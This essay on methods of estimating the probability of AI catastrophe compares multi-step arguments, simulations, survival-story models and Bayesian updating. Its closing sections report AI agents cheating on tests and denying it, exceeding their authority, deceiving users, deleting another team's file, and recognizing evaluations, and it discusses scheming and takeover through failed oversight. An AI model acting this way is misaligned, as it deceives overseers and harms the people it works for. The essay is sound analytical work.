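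Soares suspected that Carlsmith had made the same mistake. A person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every step will give each one a probability of around 50%, so the product of n steps will be around 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6% for the six premises in the report and 12.5% for a three-premise version in its appendix. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected the number of steps more than the evidence. When he tested the effect on himself, he got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, even though he was on guard against it.

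The reviews show that the format doesn't dictate the answer. Lifland used the same six premises and got 30%, and Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to 44%. Both were willing to give high probabilities to most of the steps. Still, Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above his own product, and he listed the fallacy among his objections. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, while their six medians multiply to only 0.2%. (Some of that second gap may be an accident of using medians.)

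Carlsmith discussed this problem in the report and tried to counter it with a three-premise version of the argument. He assigned 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty, and 20% to a catastrophic loss of power, which again multiply to about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and deliberately made the two consistent. He said himself that the exercise probably didn't do much to remove the bias.

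He also replied more generally that some claims do require many things to happen, which seems right as far as it goes. His example was the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be hit by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who refused to split that prediction into parts would believe it far too easily. Compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much it requires, so the aim is to find how many steps it really has.

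Splitting a step correctly leaves the total unchanged. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment could become 50% for "governments fail to stop the systems after the first disaster" and 80% for "the systems then gain permanent control", and 0.5 × 0.8 is still 0.4. But someone asked about the two parts separately might say 50% for each, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 3.2% without any new evidence. The split might also remind the estimator of a real obstacle they had overlooked, in which case the lower number is an improvement.

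Soares also objected that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as requiring several things to go wrong, when one could just as well treat survival as requiring several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and handle it competently. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with the 5% that the same moderate attitude produces in Carlsmith's format.

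Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't require all three conditions. We might survive with only 15 years, for instance, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, there has been a catastrophe, so their joint probability is a lower bound on the risk. The 22.5% is an upper bound on survival only if each of the three conditions is necessary, which is a much stronger claim. A chain of steps that ends in catastrophe is therefore easier to defend logically, but it leaves more out.

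Carlsmith agreed that his six premises leave out some ways power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity despite having little incentive to. Alignment might be easy and people might get it wrong anyway. He doubted that such cases made up as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI, but Soares thought the report's style of argument had lowered its estimate considerably more than Carlsmith realized. The premises also exclude catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as one in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Lifland put the probability of Carlsmith's scenario at 30%, and the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

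Against this, Carlsmith had a general sense that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He also noted that most of the people he discusses AI with are unusually worried about it. He tried to allow for both, but did not claim to know how well he had succeeded.

### Froolow's simulation

Carlsmith's method uses one number for each premise, even though he was very unsure of most of them. In 2022 a health economist who posts as Froolow wrote an essay that replaced each number with a range of possible values. He entered it in a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that had offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The contest version, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates), gives a main estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, compared with the fund's own figure of around 15%.

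Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises but assuming that somebody builds AGI. For each question separately, a computer then picked one respondent's answer at random, and it multiplied the chosen answers together. It did this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to explain why we might see no alien civilizations even if the average estimate of their number is large.

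A small example shows what happens. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each one we think the true probability is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. There are nine equally likely combinations:

| | Second step 10% | Second step 50% | Second step 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| First step 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| First step 90% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The mean of the nine results is 25%, the same as the product of the two averages, 50% × 50%. The median is only 9%, since five of the nine results are 9% or lower. If either probability is low, the product is low however high the other is, because multiplying by at most 100% can't raise a number. The three highest results account for 76% of the mean.

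The survey showed the same pattern. The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of the 5,000 runs and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The mean was close to 10%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world, but that if we don't, the risk may be much higher than the mean.

This is a useful correction to how people think about a number like 10%, but it is much less clear that it lowers the number. When the computer draws the probability of each step independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so replacing each average with a range can't change the mean. The 1.6% is instead the geometric mean of odds, which is useful for pooling several people's answers, but here it summarizes different worlds we might be living in.

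Readers objected to this soon after the essay appeared. If a fair coin flip decides which of two weighted coins to toss, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time, the chance of heads on the final toss, judged before the first flip, is 50%, the ordinary mean. Likewise, anyone who believed the table above would have to bet on catastrophe at 25%, even though the risk is 9% or less in most of the nine worlds. Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared more about the whole distribution than about any single summary of it.

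Another problem is that the simulation treats the steps' uncertainties as independent. It can combine Kokotajlo's view of alignment with Thorstad's view of disempowerment, although nobody holds that combination. If a pessimist gives 90% to each of two steps and an optimist gives 10% to each, their totals are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Drawing each step's probability from either person at random gives four equally likely totals of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of 25%. Half of the simulated worlds have a risk of 9%, which neither person believes.

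Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises, and multiplying each reviewer's answers together gives an average of 11%. If we mix their answers as the simulation does, the mean falls to 5.6%. The independence assumption roughly halves the estimate because people who give high numbers for one premise tend to give high numbers for the others. Bates acknowledged that the method was very fragile when steps are correlated, and hoped that a better statistician could fix it.

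The simulation also assumes that the list of steps is complete. In all 5,000 runs, catastrophe requires every step to happen, so the result doesn't reflect any doubt about the list. If other routes to catastrophe added three percentage points to the risk in every world, none of the simulated worlds would fall below 3%, and the simulation would no longer support the claim that we probably live in one that does. Bates tried merging some of the steps to leave four, but this didn't test for missing routes. It made the very lowest results rarer and hardly changed the 1.6%.

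Even so, the spread can show which question is most worth investigating. In Bates's simulation, answers about whether people could contain a misaligned AI once it had begun to gain power best separated the safe worlds from the dangerous ones, apart from answers about whether someone would deliberately use AI to end humanity. Self-described experts thought containment would fail about three times in four, while the other respondents gave it roughly even odds. The superforecasters also differed most from Carlsmith on a similar premise, to which they gave 5% and he gave 40%.

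## Counting the ways humanity could survive

Another way to estimate the probability of catastrophe, besides listing the steps that lead to it, is to list the ways humanity might survive and ask how likely it is that all of them fail. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways. If each has an even chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is about 6%. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues instead that humanity survives only if several things all go right. Calculations based on this view give much higher probabilities of doom. For example, if five independent requirements are each 80% likely to be met, there is a 67% chance that at least one is not.

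### Four survival stories

The three philosophers start from an argument with two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. To survive, we need one of the premises to be false, and each can be false in two ways:

| Survival story | What happens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI has improved quickly, and money and talent keep pouring in |
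| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race that no one of them can stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us | They would compete with us for resources and control |
| Oversight | We reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us | Safety has to be almost perfect for a very long time |

Doom here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This is narrower than AI takeover, because humanity would still count as surviving if AI systems ran the government but left people free in their private lives. The estimate covers a few thousand years, a much longer period than most estimates use, which makes all four stories harder to believe.

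A technical plateau would have to come early to save us, because even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AI systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons might be able to destroy us. Skeptics argue that language models may never learn to plan well, or may run out of human writing to learn from. The philosophers answer that such limits matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years, which seems right. Someone could reasonably expect a plateau until 2050 and still give this survival story a low probability.

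A ban would require decision-makers to believe the danger is real, judge that it outweighs the benefits, and coordinate with their rivals. The philosophers think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban. Small accidents are likely but probably wouldn't persuade anyone, and an accident large enough to persuade everyone is much less likely. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. No reaction to an accident has held back a technology for a thousand years.

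Alignment in this sense requires little. An AI system that cared only about abstract mathematics would count as aligned if it left us alone. But it would still need energy and chips that people also want, and it might resist being controlled. Developers would also have little use for indifferent systems and would go on to build others. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that none of this shows the conflict would be destructive, since countries also have conflicting goals and seldom wipe each other out. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, and that humans may be unable to deter far more powerful systems. This answer works well for superintelligence, but less well for their own example of millions of human-level systems, where the two sides might be more evenly matched.

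The long period weakens oversight most, because human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to 26% over 3,000 years, and keeping the total below 5% would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 58,000. The risk need not stay constant, and AI could help make AI safer. But the philosophers expect safety to fall behind from time to time, partly because developers who have safe systems will use the opportunity to build stronger ones.

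### The calculation

The authors treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Doom requires every layer to fail:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(no alignment | no plateau of either kind) × P(no oversight | all three others fail)

They compare it to tossing up to four weighted coins, where we toss the next coin only if the last one came up tails, and four tails in a row means destruction. They give five examples, in which each percentage is the chance that a layer works if the earlier ones have failed:

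| Estimator | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives every layer between 5% and 25%, and they report a range of roughly 24% to 81% for doom. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75^4. (Five layers would give 24%.)

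Hawthorne and his coauthors think the obstacles are serious enough to rule out the strong optimist's numbers, and they conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together a 75% chance to bring the risk of doom down to 5%. This is a useful check, but many people would readily accept those numbers. The 5% figure is also sensitive to small changes in each layer's chance of working. If each of the four layers has a 60% chance, the risk is 2.6%, and if each has a 40% chance, it is 13%.

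### When the layers fail together

Some of the obstacles have a common source, although the authors describe them as structurally independent. The race that makes a ban unlikely also tempts developers to give up some control over their systems in exchange for more power. The authors themselves note that conflict between AI systems and humans would make both alignment and oversight harder.

Shared causes raise the probability that all four layers fail, just as they raise the total with Carlsmith's premises. Suppose developers are equally likely to race or to cooperate, and each layer has an 80% chance of failing if they race and a 20% chance if they cooperate. Each layer then fails half the time overall, but all four fail about 21% of the time, rather than the 6.25% expected if the failures were independent.

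Grossi argues that oversight may depend on alignment, because our best way to control powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if those other systems are aligned. If half of the promising methods of oversight depend on alignment in this way, someone who gave oversight a 50% chance of working should lower that to 25% once alignment has failed. The probability of doom then rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. If a ban is also one of the methods of oversight, a similar calculation gives 10.4%. Grossi divides the methods equally because he has no information about them, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction of the change is convincing. If developers rely on today's models to align and supervise their successors, alignment and oversight may be closer to one layer than two.

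Attempting one layer can also weaken another. In Grossi's example, governments respond to a warning by trying to ban AI, and research loses its funding. A powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the people who have to control it have only outdated methods. Suppose the ban has a 10% chance of success, but a failed attempt raises the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 70%. If each of the other layers has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 15.8%, with the attempt and 12.5% without it. If the ban had a 50% chance of success, the attempt would lower the risk to 8.8%.

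Hawthorne and his coauthors describe the opposite problem, in which good oversight prevents a ban. In their scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger system defeats the technology and destroys humanity. They think people should be ready to push for a ban when an accident occurs, though they don't conclude that we should allow accidents. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) makes the related point that restricting access to powerful models may prevent some disasters while making a dangerous concentration of power more likely.

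### Missing stories and incomplete protection

The calculation also assumes that the list of survival stories is complete. In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that humanity might survive because many powerful AI systems keep each other in check, even if many of them are misaligned and humans control none of them. If people overlook stories like this, their estimate of doom will be too high. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, so it is likely to be too low. Dung therefore suggests treating the estimate based on survival stories as an upper bound on the risk and the estimate based on arguments for catastrophe as a lower bound.

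If the bounds conflict, something is wrong. For example, someone who thinks the risk is at least 10% can't also give each of the four layers an even chance of working, because that puts the risk at no more than 6.25%. They would have to think that the layers have, on average, at least a 56% chance of failing. But each bound is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. A person who is much too hopeful about a ban will get an "upper bound" that is too low.

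Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and are willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. Suppose a powerful AI system has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If there are thousands and they bargain, the aligned half might secure about half of the world's resources, and humanity would survive. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might be more capable, or it might be easy for a few of them to destroy us. The argument also depends on the systems turning out differently from one another. If developers train them all in similar ways, they may well be all aligned or all misaligned, and having thousands wouldn't help.

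The authors doubt they have missed much else. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party, where illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter probably cover most of the reasons to stay home. The comparison is weaker than it looks because we have experience with parties but not with superintelligence. Grossi shows that one more unknown survival story with a 50% chance would halve the risk to 3.1%, and four would lower it to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many to add, or whether each should get a probability near 50%.

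In another reply, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions whether one working layer is always enough. She distinguishes sudden disasters from risks that build up gradually, as they do in banking before a financial crisis. Fairly ordinary AI could spread through government, business and the military until society was so fragile that some shock brought it down. A technical plateau wouldn't necessarily prevent that. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI could destroy humanity in this way, even over centuries, it was powerful enough that no plateau had occurred by their definition. This keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau harder to reach, so anyone who accepts the answer should give the first layer a lower probability.

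### Is doom or survival the conjunction?

A conjunctive outcome requires several things to happen together, while a disjunctive one happens if any one of several things does. Doom is conjunctive in the survival-stories model, but Soares thinks it is disjunctive. He puts the probability of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90% and divides what has to go right into three areas. The world needs a workable strategy for using AGI to prevent destruction, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organizations that build AGI have to be run well enough to handle it safely. His estimate excludes deliberate misuse, which would be a further danger.

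If survival depends on meeting five independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the probability of doom is 1 - 0.8^5, or 67%. Shared causes lower the risk in this case, because when failures cluster in the same worlds, there are more worlds in which nothing fails. If each requirement has a 95% chance of being met in a competent world and a 65% chance in an incompetent one, and the two worlds are equally likely, each requirement still has an 80% chance overall, but the probability of doom falls to 56%.

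Soares's 90% depends on his estimates for each area as well as on the structure of his argument. If his three areas were the only requirements, the chances of getting them right would have to average below about 46% to produce that figure. Someone who accepted the structure could still be much more hopeful about each area.

People often choose a structure by treating one outcome as the default. Greg_Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked forum readers who weren't very worried what they expected to happen instead. Joshua Blake replied that most arguments for doom need quite a few hypotheses to be true, which makes doom unlikely to begin with. David Johnston, also replying, multiplied the probabilities of three things he thought had to go right. He gave a 99% chance that people keep investing a sensible amount in controlling AI, 65% that no sudden change makes this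 inadequate, and 70% that politics then produces an acceptable outcome. The product is about 45%, but he noted that people might succeed even if the second condition failed, by investing more, so the true chance of a good outcome was somewhat higher.

Two tests help show whether something on the list is a layer or a requirement. It is a layer if getting it right would save us even if everything else went wrong, and a requirement if getting it wrong would doom us even if everything else went right. A permanent technical plateau is a layer, at least for sudden disasters. Good management at an AI company is neither. It isn't a layer because a well-run company could still be unable to align its systems, and it isn't a requirement because a lasting ban would protect us from badly run companies too.

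Many items fail both tests because they are requirements within a layer. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a technical plateau, and eight other things each have an independent 70% chance. Three are the conditions for a ban: belief in the danger, a judgment that it outweighs the benefits, and coordination. Three are conditions for alignment: someone finds a method that works on very powerful systems, every developer of such systems uses it, and the systems' goals stay acceptable over time. The last two are that people can detect a dangerous system and that they can disable it. The answer then depends almost entirely on how we combine them:

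| What is enough for survival, if there is no technical plateau | Doom |
|---|---|
| Any one of the eight | 0.006% |
| All the conditions for a ban, or all those for alignment, or both those for oversight | 20% |
| All eight together | 85% |

The middle row seems closest to the truth. Soares's structure fits best if somebody is about to build AGI and no plateau has prevented it, because a single missing piece could then ruin the outcome. The survival-stories model fits better for the whole future as seen from today, because a ban or a plateau would make most of his requirements unnecessary. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anything other than successful alignment could save us.

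### Comparing how much thinking goes to good and bad ends

Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, took a different approach in a 2023 talk on how to make your own guess. She focused on one scenario, in which AI agents with bad goals gain control of the future, and treated thinking as a resource like gasoline. Eight billion people do about 8 billion years of thinking each year and use it to get what they want. AI will produce far more of this "cognitive labor", so she asked how much of it will go towards bad futures and how much towards good ones.

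She offered some rough guesses:

- 28% of the new labor is done by AI systems that are agents, meaning they pursue goals of their own, and the rest by systems that are merely tools.
- The agents can spend half of their own labor on their own goals. The other half goes on the work people want from them.
- They also gain control of 20% of the labor done by tools.
- Half of their goals are bad.

The agents' own labor makes up 0.28 × 0.5, or 14% of the total, and the tools they control add 0.72 × 0.2, or another 14%. Half of this combined 28% goes towards bad goals, which is 14% of all labor. Humans direct the remaining 72%, but they spend much of it on things that have little to do with the long-run future. If they put less than about a fifth of it towards a good future, and we ignore agents with harmless goals, more labor would go towards bad goals than towards a good future.

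Grace then replaced the single guesses with ranges and found that more labor went toward bad goals than good ones in 27% of the resulting worlds. She lowered this to about 18%, because agents with different bad goals would interfere with each other and because humans might still own most of the money and property. Her overall probability of doom that morning was 19%. She told the audience that she had made the numbers up and might change her mind the next day.

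Grace guessed that half of the goals are bad, a lower share than many worried researchers would give. They often argue that there are vastly more possible goals than good ones, so an AI system is unlikely to end up with a good one. Grace replied that there are vastly more ways to arrange metal than ways to make a car, and people make cars all the time. She gave more weight to the worry that a system might behave well in training only because it understood that this would keep it running.

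Her model still multiplies several guesses, and she thought it probably committed the multiple-stage fallacy. But most of its numbers are shares of a resource rather than probabilities of events, so each part can go partly right, and good work in one place can outweigh a little misalignment in another. The model therefore suits a world with many AI systems of mixed quality better than a list of layers does.

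This argument is weakest in assuming that the side with more cognitive labor usually wins. Destroying something can take much less effort than protecting it, so agents with 1% of the world's cognitive labor might be able to cause a catastrophe if they could design a pathogen. Grace also discussed the objection that a world with a few dangerous agents may only be safe for now. She thought it was too demanding to call a situation an existential risk unless someone can explain how we will be fine forever. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set a standard close to that, since their layers have to hold for thousands of years. This difference alone could lead someone who agreed with both about the next few decades to estimate a higher probability of catastrophe by their standard than by hers.

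## Revising an estimate when new evidence arrives

A person's p(doom) should change when they learn something relevant, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, which is odds of 1:9, and then observes something three times as likely in worlds headed for catastrophe as in worlds that aren't. She multiplies the first number by three, which gives odds of 3:9, or a probability of 25%. In general:

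new odds = old odds × P(observation | catastrophe) / P(observation | no catastrophe)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 would raise an estimate of 1% to 2.9%, and an estimate of 50% to 75%. A ratio of one third would lower our forecaster's estimate from 10% to 3.6%. A ratio of 1 would leave it at 10%, even if the news were dramatic.

The ratio is hard to estimate. A doctor can calculate it for a medical test by counting how often sick and healthy people test positive, but nobody has a sample of worlds that ended in an AI catastrophe. Suppose the forecaster reads that an AI agent broke into another company's computers. She thinks something like this would have happened by now in 90% of worlds headed for catastrophe and 60% of safe ones. Her ratio is 1.5, so she raises her estimate from 10% to 14%. A colleague also starts at 10% and accepts the 90% figure, but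 thinks it would have happened in only 30% of safe worlds. His ratio is 3, so he moves to 25%. They disagree only about how likely such a break-in would be in a safe world, which people seldom consider when they read alarming news.

A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. If she starts at 10%, reads two articles about one incident, and applies a likelihood ratio of 3 to each, she ends up at 50% instead of 25%.

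### Expecting to be more worried later

Anyone who expects to be more worried next year should usually be more worried now. Carlsmith made this argument in a 2023 essay, using the example of GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and knows that their p(doom) would be 50% if it were and 10% if it weren't. Their estimate today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But a person who can't yet picture such a model may say 10% now, then be shocked into a much higher estimate when it arrives, even though they had expected it.

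A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. This limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Someone at 10% can't consistently give a 51% chance to being at 20% or more next year, because 0.51 × 20% is already more than 10%. The chance that an estimate will grow by a factor of x is at most 1 in x. David Thorstad, who gave Carlsmith's argument a probability of 0.00002%, would have to be at least 99.99% sure that he will never see evidence that takes him above 0.2%. Likewise, a pessimist at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

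Carlsmith made this mistake himself. His 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 assumed a 65% chance that people would build the dangerous kind of system by then, so it implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. He realized that he expected to be much more worried than an 8% risk would justify once such systems existed. This explains at least part of his later move to more than 10%.

It is sometimes reasonable to expect an estimate to rise. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is going down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers. Their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so a mile downstream. They should therefore think there is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who expects superintelligence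 but thinks it will probably go well should expect to grow slightly more worried as it gets closer. But a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% when no sign appears has either learned something else or had the wrong estimate before.

One objection is that fear may be a poor guide. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith accepts this, but he generally trusts his future self more because he will have seen more by then. That seems reasonable for AI, where most of the relevant facts are still to come, but Bayes' rule can't settle how far to trust one's future self.

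### People who changed their estimates

The blogger Liam Robins raised his p(doom) from 3.38% in 2025 to 17.42% in August 2026, a roughly sixfold increase in odds, but very little of that came from new evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) starts from a list of claims that would each undermine the case for doom. Robins had become more confident that AGI is coming soon. He had also become less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness, since more capable systems had done things they admitted were wrong, such as breaking into other organizations' databases. But he raised his estimate of the chance that people could catch and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%, because dangers now seemed likely to emerge gradually. Together these changes moved the probability of doom he drew from the arguments from 37.5% to 42.2%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

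The rest of the increase came from a change of method. In 2025 Robins had divided his number by more than ten because past predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters weren't very worried, and AI developers and officials seemed calm. A year later he adjusted only for the superforecasters' view. He gave 60% of the weight to their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050, which was 0.88%, and 40% to his own estimate of 42.22%, which produced 17.42%. The same method would have turned his 2025 number into about 15.5%, so the year's evidence accounts for roughly 2 of the 14 points and the change of method for about 12. Robins called his weighting largely arbitrary. A geometric mean of the odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%.

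Paul Christiano's estimates have changed mostly in their timing. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. In November 2026, opening the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a "high risk" of one within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He explained that what he had seen in the previous three to six months was roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad.

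In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days later, Christiano said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He had put it at 4% in September. This may not be an increase, since 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in terms of odds ratios. He also said that if nobody slows down, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and significantly more than a 10% chance of takeover. If nearly all of the danger comes from superintelligence, these estimates imply a takeover risk of well over 30% should it arrive in the coming year.

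Dan Hendrycks's estimate rose from about 20% to more than 80% in two years, a larger change than any of these. His odds went from about 1:4 to more than 4:1. Evidence alone would justify that change only if it were at least 16 times as likely in doomed worlds as in safe ones. A change in his method or his definition of doom could also explain some of the rise.

People also revise their estimates downward, though they seem to publicize it less. The 2025 post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the probability of scheming at about 15%, down from the roughly 25% its writer would likely have guessed in 2022. Scheming here means that an AI system performs well in training in order to protect its own long-term goals, and the estimate is for the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. To justify the change, which takes the odds from 1:3 to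 about 1:5.7, the evidence would have to be about half as likely if such systems were going to scheme as if they were not.

That evidence came mainly from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The model has a lot of knowledge about how developers train AI and plenty of room to plan, and it sometimes cheats, yet its written reasoning in ordinary training showed no trace of scheming. According to the post, this is because a model learns much less from being rewarded on tasks than it has already learned from human writing. Rewards mostly teach it better ways to solve problems, so its reasoning stays close to a human pattern that is mostly benign. A commenter objected that one of OpenAI's experimental models had reasoned at length about what its graders wanted. The writer replied that those examples came from tests with prompts that pointed towards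 such behavior. The writer also says that this reassurance hardly extends to vastly superhuman systems, and still supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

A forecaster can guard against choosing a convenient likelihood ratio by writing down the likely observations in advance. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) put the chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming at about 25%, and asked how far he should expect that estimate to move by various future dates. Readers can later check whether it moved as he expected.

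### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The main kinds of evidence point in different directions, and some affect the timing of the risk more than its total:

| Evidence | Effect on the risk | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress, and AI doing more AI research | Raises it | Strong for the next few years, weaker for the century |
| Agents that cheat or exceed their instructions | Raises it | Moderate |
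| Less cheating by some of the newest models | Lowers it | Weak |
| Models that recognize tests | Raises it slightly | Weak alone, but it makes good test results less reassuring |
| No catastrophe so far | Lowers it | Very weak |
| More political interest in slowing down | Lowers it | Weak so far |

#### The pace of progress

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By the spring, METR had measured a model that could complete tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% reliability. If someone thinks superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, raising their estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2050 from 50% to 80% raises their estimate of the risk by that date from 10%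 to 16%. The effect is much smaller for someone who was already nearly certain that it would arrive by then.

The automation of AI research matters more because it could accelerate progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical than staff at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations, so we can infer little about the field from the proportion. The interviews also predate the rapid progress of 2026. It may be more useful to know that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the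 systems best at this work for their own use. If they do, outsiders will see the most important evidence late.

#### Cheating and overreach

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online. These results are evidence that training for good behavior doesn't reliably produce it. They are weaker evidence of a coming takeover, because an agent can cheat on a task without having any goal beyond a good score.

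In 25 of the cases in METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also judged that keeping a rogue system running despite a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' demonstrated abilities. This evidence only partly matches the finding that skeptics in the 2023 debate said would worry them.

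The newest models appear to cheat less. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The differences between companies suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce this behavior if they try. These differences also mean that the safest model's rate is a poor guide to the others, and that the risk may depend on the least careful developer.

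The low rates are less precise than they look. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so if each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run. Even if the rate is exactly right, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks. These results also don't contradict the UK's, which count a model as having cheated even if it cheats very rarely. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that more capable models may get better at finding new ways to cheat, so improvement may not continue. These tests are important because of the view, quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), that small-scale cheating is a sign of what a model would do when more is at stake.

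#### Good behavior, or awareness of the test

A model that rarely cheats in tests may be well aligned, or it may know that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. Christiano said in his lectures that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for, according to Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026).

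Odds make it possible to see how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is badly misaligned, and a well-aligned model has a 90% chance of getting a low cheating score. (It might still cheat out of clumsiness.) The model then gets a low score:

| Chance that a misaligned model gets a low score | Likelihood ratio | New probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, because it can't recognize tests | 0.33 | 7.7% |
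| 80%, because it usually can | 0.89 | 18.2% |
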